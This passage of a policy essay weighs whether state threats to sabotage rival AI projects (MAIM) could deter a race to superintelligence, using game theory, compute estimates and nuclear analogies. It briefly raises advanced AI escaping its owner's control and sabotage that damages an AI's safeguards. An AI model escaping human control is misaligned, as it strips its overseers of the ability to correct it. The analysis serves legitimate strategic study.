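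Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at producing advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Factories and large data centres are easier to monitor than research, but states would have to limit computing power that people could also use for medicine, science and business.

### When sabotage only causes delay

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that gives up its AI project to avoid sabotage loses roughly as much as it would if the sabotage succeeded. It might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails.

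How reliable would sabotage have to be to change the state's mind? Suppose superintelligence is worth 1,000 to the leader, the project costs 50, and sabotage has a probability s of stopping it completely. Carrying on is worthwhile if

(1 − s) × 1,000 > 50,

which is true unless sabotage succeeds more than 95 per cent of the time. If carrying on also creates a 20 per cent chance of a war in which the leader would lose 1,000, the expected cost rises to 250, and sabotage needs to work only a little more than 75 per cent of the time. The threat of a wider war can make up for unreliable sabotage, but then the deterrent depends largely on the danger that MAIM is supposed to reduce.

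Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects without stopping them. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, he often saw the American and Chinese teams sabotage each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but espionage, cyberattacks and even physical strikes never stopped AI development. He acknowledges that this is a small sample. The results of such exercises also depend on what their designers assume an attack would achieve.

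A delay could still help a follower. In the earlier example, replacing half of a fast-growing stock of compute took seven months, almost as long as the present American lead. The follower might catch up in that time if the leader did not damage the follower's data centres in return. A follower could also weaken the leader's trust in its own AI. Delaney suggests that China could merely claim to have planted malicious code in American training runs. The United States might then hesitate to use its models in its armed forces, even if it found no such code.

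Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state from building superintelligence. It could persuade the state to use less dangerous methods and to shift money from research to protecting its project. A state that refused all talks and protected its project heavily would also reveal its intentions, which would help others justify stronger action. These benefits are real but fall well short of deterrence. A rival that is slower and better protected may also be harder to stop later.

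Timing is a bigger difficulty. Abecassis thinks a recursion could lead to superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. But even months may not be enough for the gradual escalation they recommend. If a state needs a month to carry out each of four steps and see how the rival responds, the whole sequence takes four months. If the recursion takes three, the state must skip a step or give the rival less time to back down. A state that expected a very fast recursion might start with its most destructive option.

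### Whether the threats could start the war

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would risk serious sabotage, because the United States could threaten to retaliate. The 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a similar American threat as evidence that vague red lines work. But if that threat deters attacks on American infrastructure, it may also deter China from sabotaging American data centres, in which case MAIM would fail at the first serious step.

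China might take the risk if its leaders believed that the alternative was permanent domination, but they would have to be very sure of that and persuade the United States of it too. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments now treat AI training as a normal activity and a missile attack on a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand superintelligence. They compare it to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. But if AI moves as fast as they expect, governments may have only a few years, or even months, to change their minds. If they do so at different times, one side may think it is enforcing an accepted rule while the other thinks it has been attacked without cause.

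Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the real coercion and that sabotage would be self-defence. They compare MAIM to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison leaves out the main difficulty, which is that the United States, China and Russia, unlike Iran, could all retaliate with nuclear weapons.

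The strongest argument for MAIM is that the danger of attack exists whether or not anyone adopts it. A country with a weak AI industry, like Russia, might prefer an outright preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. If states are likely to attack anyway, they would be better off with an agreed escalation ladder and a way to communicate than with improvised strikes. But planning for sabotage also makes sabotage easier. A government that has prepared cyberweapons, chosen targets and told its officials that sabotage is legitimate may use force in a crisis that it would otherwise have waited out.

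Wildeford and Delaney describe a very different option, in which the United States would harden and conceal its AI projects and commit to massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them. This would preserve its chance of winning the race but give China more reason to attack before the protection was complete. They admit this is risky, but don't think it is obviously riskier than a poorly coordinated version of MAIM.

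Much would depend on whether the state making the threat was also willing to slow down. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would see the sabotage as an attempt to take the lead. Delaney thinks if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for American restraint. Such an offer would make the threat look more like a demand for safety and give American leaders a less humiliating way to back down.

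### Comparing the two kinds of deterrence

Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM by how closely it resembles nuclear deterrence, because their case for it rests on features of AI. Their objection is reasonable, but the differences still help show where a threat against an AI project would be weaker than a nuclear threat, or more tempting to carry out.

| Property | Nuclear retaliation | Threats against AI projects |
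|---|---|---|
| Type of deterrence | Mainly punishment | Mainly denial, with punishment at the top of the ladder |
| Can the victim make good the loss? | Not the loss of life, and cities only over decades | Usually, within months or a few years |
| Can others count and test the forces? | They can estimate launchers and watch missile tests | They can count missiles, but not secret access to networks |
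| Does the victim know who attacked? | Usually | Usually after a missile strike, often not after covert sabotage |
| How clear is the threshold? | Clear for a nuclear attack, less clear for smaller attacks | Unclear, because research becomes automated gradually |
| Does the threat still work after the rival succeeds? | Yes, if enough weapons survive | Much less, because the rival can copy its AI and use it for defence |

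Nuclear retaliation works as a threat of punishment even though it doesn't save the country that carries it out, but a threat of denial has to make the AI project fail, or at least make failure look likely. Abecassis notes that strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment because it is less likely to escalate. That holds when a country fortifies its own border. But under MAIM, a state denies its rival success by attacking property in the rival's territory, so the rival may not notice the difference between denial and punishment.

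Revealing a cyberweapon makes it less useful, while a missile can be displayed without this drawback. Cyberattacks, the mildest threats on the escalation ladder, are therefore the hardest to prove in advance. A state that wants to be believed may rely instead on missiles, which everyone can see but are much more likely to start a war.

Wildeford and Delaney worry that nobody may know whom to punish for an AI-assisted attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing, because a developer who expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason to stop, whoever the saboteur is. Their answer works for the threat of losing the project, but not for the escalation ladder, which uses attacks as warnings. A Chinese government attack on an American training run fails as a warning if American engineers think the equipment broke down. A warning could also backfire if Russia carried out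 the attack and the United States blamed China. A government would therefore have to reveal its role to make its warning clear, giving up the secrecy that made the attack relatively safe.

Wildeford and Delaney add that nuclear weapons do not act on their own, whereas advanced AI might escape its owner's control. Two nuclear states can coexist for decades as long as neither fires. A rival's promise not to use its AI as a weapon is much less reassuring to a state that believes the AI might get out of control. Sabotage might increase this danger if it damaged the AI's safeguards but left the AI running.

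The last row of the table may matter most in a crisis. A state with safe missile submarines can wait because it will still be able to retaliate later, but a state that threatens an AI project has to act before the project succeeds. Once the rival has superintelligence, it may be able to detect intruders, copy the model to many sites and develop new defences. Waiting gives the threatening state better evidence of what its rival is doing but less time to act on it. Leaders who expect the opportunity to disappear may therefore attack on evidence they would consider inadequate in a nuclear crisis.

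### What a partial success is worth

An attack that destroyed 80 per cent of Russia's deployed warheads would leave about 360, and destroying the same share of China's arsenal would leave about 124. Retaliation with either number could be catastrophic for the attacker. The first warheads to arrive do the most damage, as in the American estimates from the 1960s, so an attacker has to destroy almost the whole arsenal before its own danger falls much.

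Destroying 80 per cent of a rival's compute can achieve much more than destroying 80 per cent of its nuclear weapons, because a single surviving submarine can defeat a nuclear first strike. By the earlier estimates, China would need about two years to replace 80 per cent of its compute with its own and smuggled chips, and more than three with only its own. Even a smaller loss would slow its research.

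How reliable an attacker's weapons have to be depends on how many targets they must disable. The table compares having to disable at least 16 of 20 equal targets with having to disable all 20, assuming the attack on each target succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of success against each target | Chance of disabling at least 16 | Chance of disabling all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | 1% |
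| 90% | 96% | 12% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 36% |
| 99% | Nearly 100% | 82% |

An attacker whose weapons work 90 per cent of the time could be confident of disabling most of a rival's data centres, but would probably fail to disarm a nuclear force of the same size. A state could therefore be ready to attack data centres years before it could attempt a disarming strike, and the attack on data centres may not require superior AI.

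An 80 per cent loss of compute doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds, though. A determined government could give the leading developer most of the chips that survived. If a project is only weeks from a breakthrough that needs little further training, the attacker may have to stop nearly all of the project's remaining work, which would make attacking compute almost as demanding as attacking warheads.

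### Why striking first might not pay

A nuclear first strike is tempting partly because it protects the attacker, since a missile destroyed on the ground can't hit a city. Destroying data centres gives the attacker less protection, because the missiles, saboteurs and much of the cyber equipment that a state would use to retaliate are somewhere else. If China destroyed American data centres, the United States could still attack Chinese ones.

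Even a very successful first strike might bring the follower no lasting gain in relative strength if the leader retaliated in kind. If China destroyed 80 per cent of the 14 million H100-equivalents that American companies own, 2.8 million would remain. If the United States then destroyed 80 per cent of the 1.8 million inside China, 360,000 would remain, and the American lead would still be nearly eight to one, as before. China would probably also take longer to replace its losses.

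This weakens Arnold's argument about a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack its AI project and so decides to attack first. Bombing the rival's data centres would do little to stop the rival from bombing one's own. The spiral makes more sense for cyberattacks if the rival's cyber forces depend on AI running in the same data centres, because a first strike could then disable those forces as well as the project.

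A country that is behind in AI might still attack first to gain time. If its government expects the rival to have superintelligence within months, it may prefer an exchange of attacks that sets both countries back by a year or two, even if their relative positions stay the same. It may also prefer this if it mainly fears that someone will lose control of AI. A leading country that wants to keep its monopoly has another reason to attack, because it may expect its better AI to protect its data centres from retaliation.

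Sabotage is also more tempting because failure has milder consequences for the attacker. A state whose disarming strike fails may lose its cities, whereas one whose covert sabotage fails may lose only its access to a network, possibly without anyone knowing it tried. States may therefore sabotage projects that are probably harmless. Suppose an alarm has a 32 per cent chance of being real, as in the earlier example, and sabotage would lower the chance of domination by 30 percentage points if it is. On average, sabotage then lowers that chance by almost 10 points, which reduces the expected loss by 48 if the loss from domination is 500. If the added risk of war carries an expected loss of 30, sabotage is still worthwhile even though the project is about twice as likely to be harmless as dangerous, but a missile strike with an expected loss of 200 would not be.

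The likely result is frequent covert sabotage and only rare physical attacks, but each covert attack carries some risk of major war. If each independently added a 3 per cent risk, ten attacks would create a 26 per cent chance of at least one major war. A government that judged each operation separately might never notice the total risk. Surviving data centres don't threaten the attacker with immediate destruction, so leaders may find it easier to begin a sabotage campaign than a nuclear war. But the victim still has its nuclear weapons, and even minor sabotage could escalate until it used them.

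### Sabotage as a trap for both sides

RAND researchers have used game theory to explain why two states might end up in a race or sabotage each other when neither wants to. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by acting against the other, but both would do better if they cooperated. In the simplest version of the model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the players sabotage each other.

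In an invented example, two states each get 3 points if neither sabotages the other. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both do, each gets 1. A state gets one more point by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and end up with 1 point instead of 3.

In many games of this kind, repetition encourages cooperation because a player that cheats can expect punishment in later rounds. With these numbers, the states can sustain cooperation if each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one and expects a single betrayal to end cooperation for good. But Root finds that repetition, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all make competition between the two countries worse. One possible explanation is that an AGI breakthrough might end the game. If a state expects to win so completely that its rival can never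 punish it, future rounds give it no reason to cooperate.

Root's simplest result supports the prediction that states will sabotage one another's AI, but not the hope that threats alone will keep them from racing. If MAIM worked, states would hold back for fear of sabotage and seldom carry it out. In Root's game they do carry it out, much as the teams did in the exercises Abecassis describes.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models only the decision to race, not sabotage. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk, and exactly one of them gets AGI. Speeding up makes a country more likely to get AGI but increases the risks. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks, both countries tend to speed up. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still race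 because each fears that the other will, but cooperation becomes more stable.

In both models, cooperation is more likely when the two countries worry about shared dangers, such as losing control of AI or its spread to terrorists. The pessimistic results are partly due to the assumptions. Abraham and colleagues assume that one country must win and that both know the same facts. If several countries reached AGI at about the same time, being first would be worth less, and so would sabotage. A real government may also have different information from its rival and little control over the companies that do the research.

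Mazarr would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would agree to limits unless they could detect violations and stop them by force. Both sides want agreements that make AI competition less dangerous, but they disagree partly about what has to come first. Mazarr hopes to reach them without first making attacks on AI projects a normal part of policy, while Hendrycks and Khoja think states will rush to accept inspections only if they have something to fear.

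Inspections would help under either approach, but negotiators would have to decide what inspectors should look for. Counting chips and confirming where they are would be relatively simple, but it wouldn't show whether those chips were serving customers or running thousands of automated researchers. Inspectors would need information about the work inside the data centres to find that out. Companies would want to keep that information from competitors, and governments would want to keep it from foreign spies. Limits on total compute would require less intrusive inspections, but both countries would have to give up some harmless uses of AI along with the dangerous ones.
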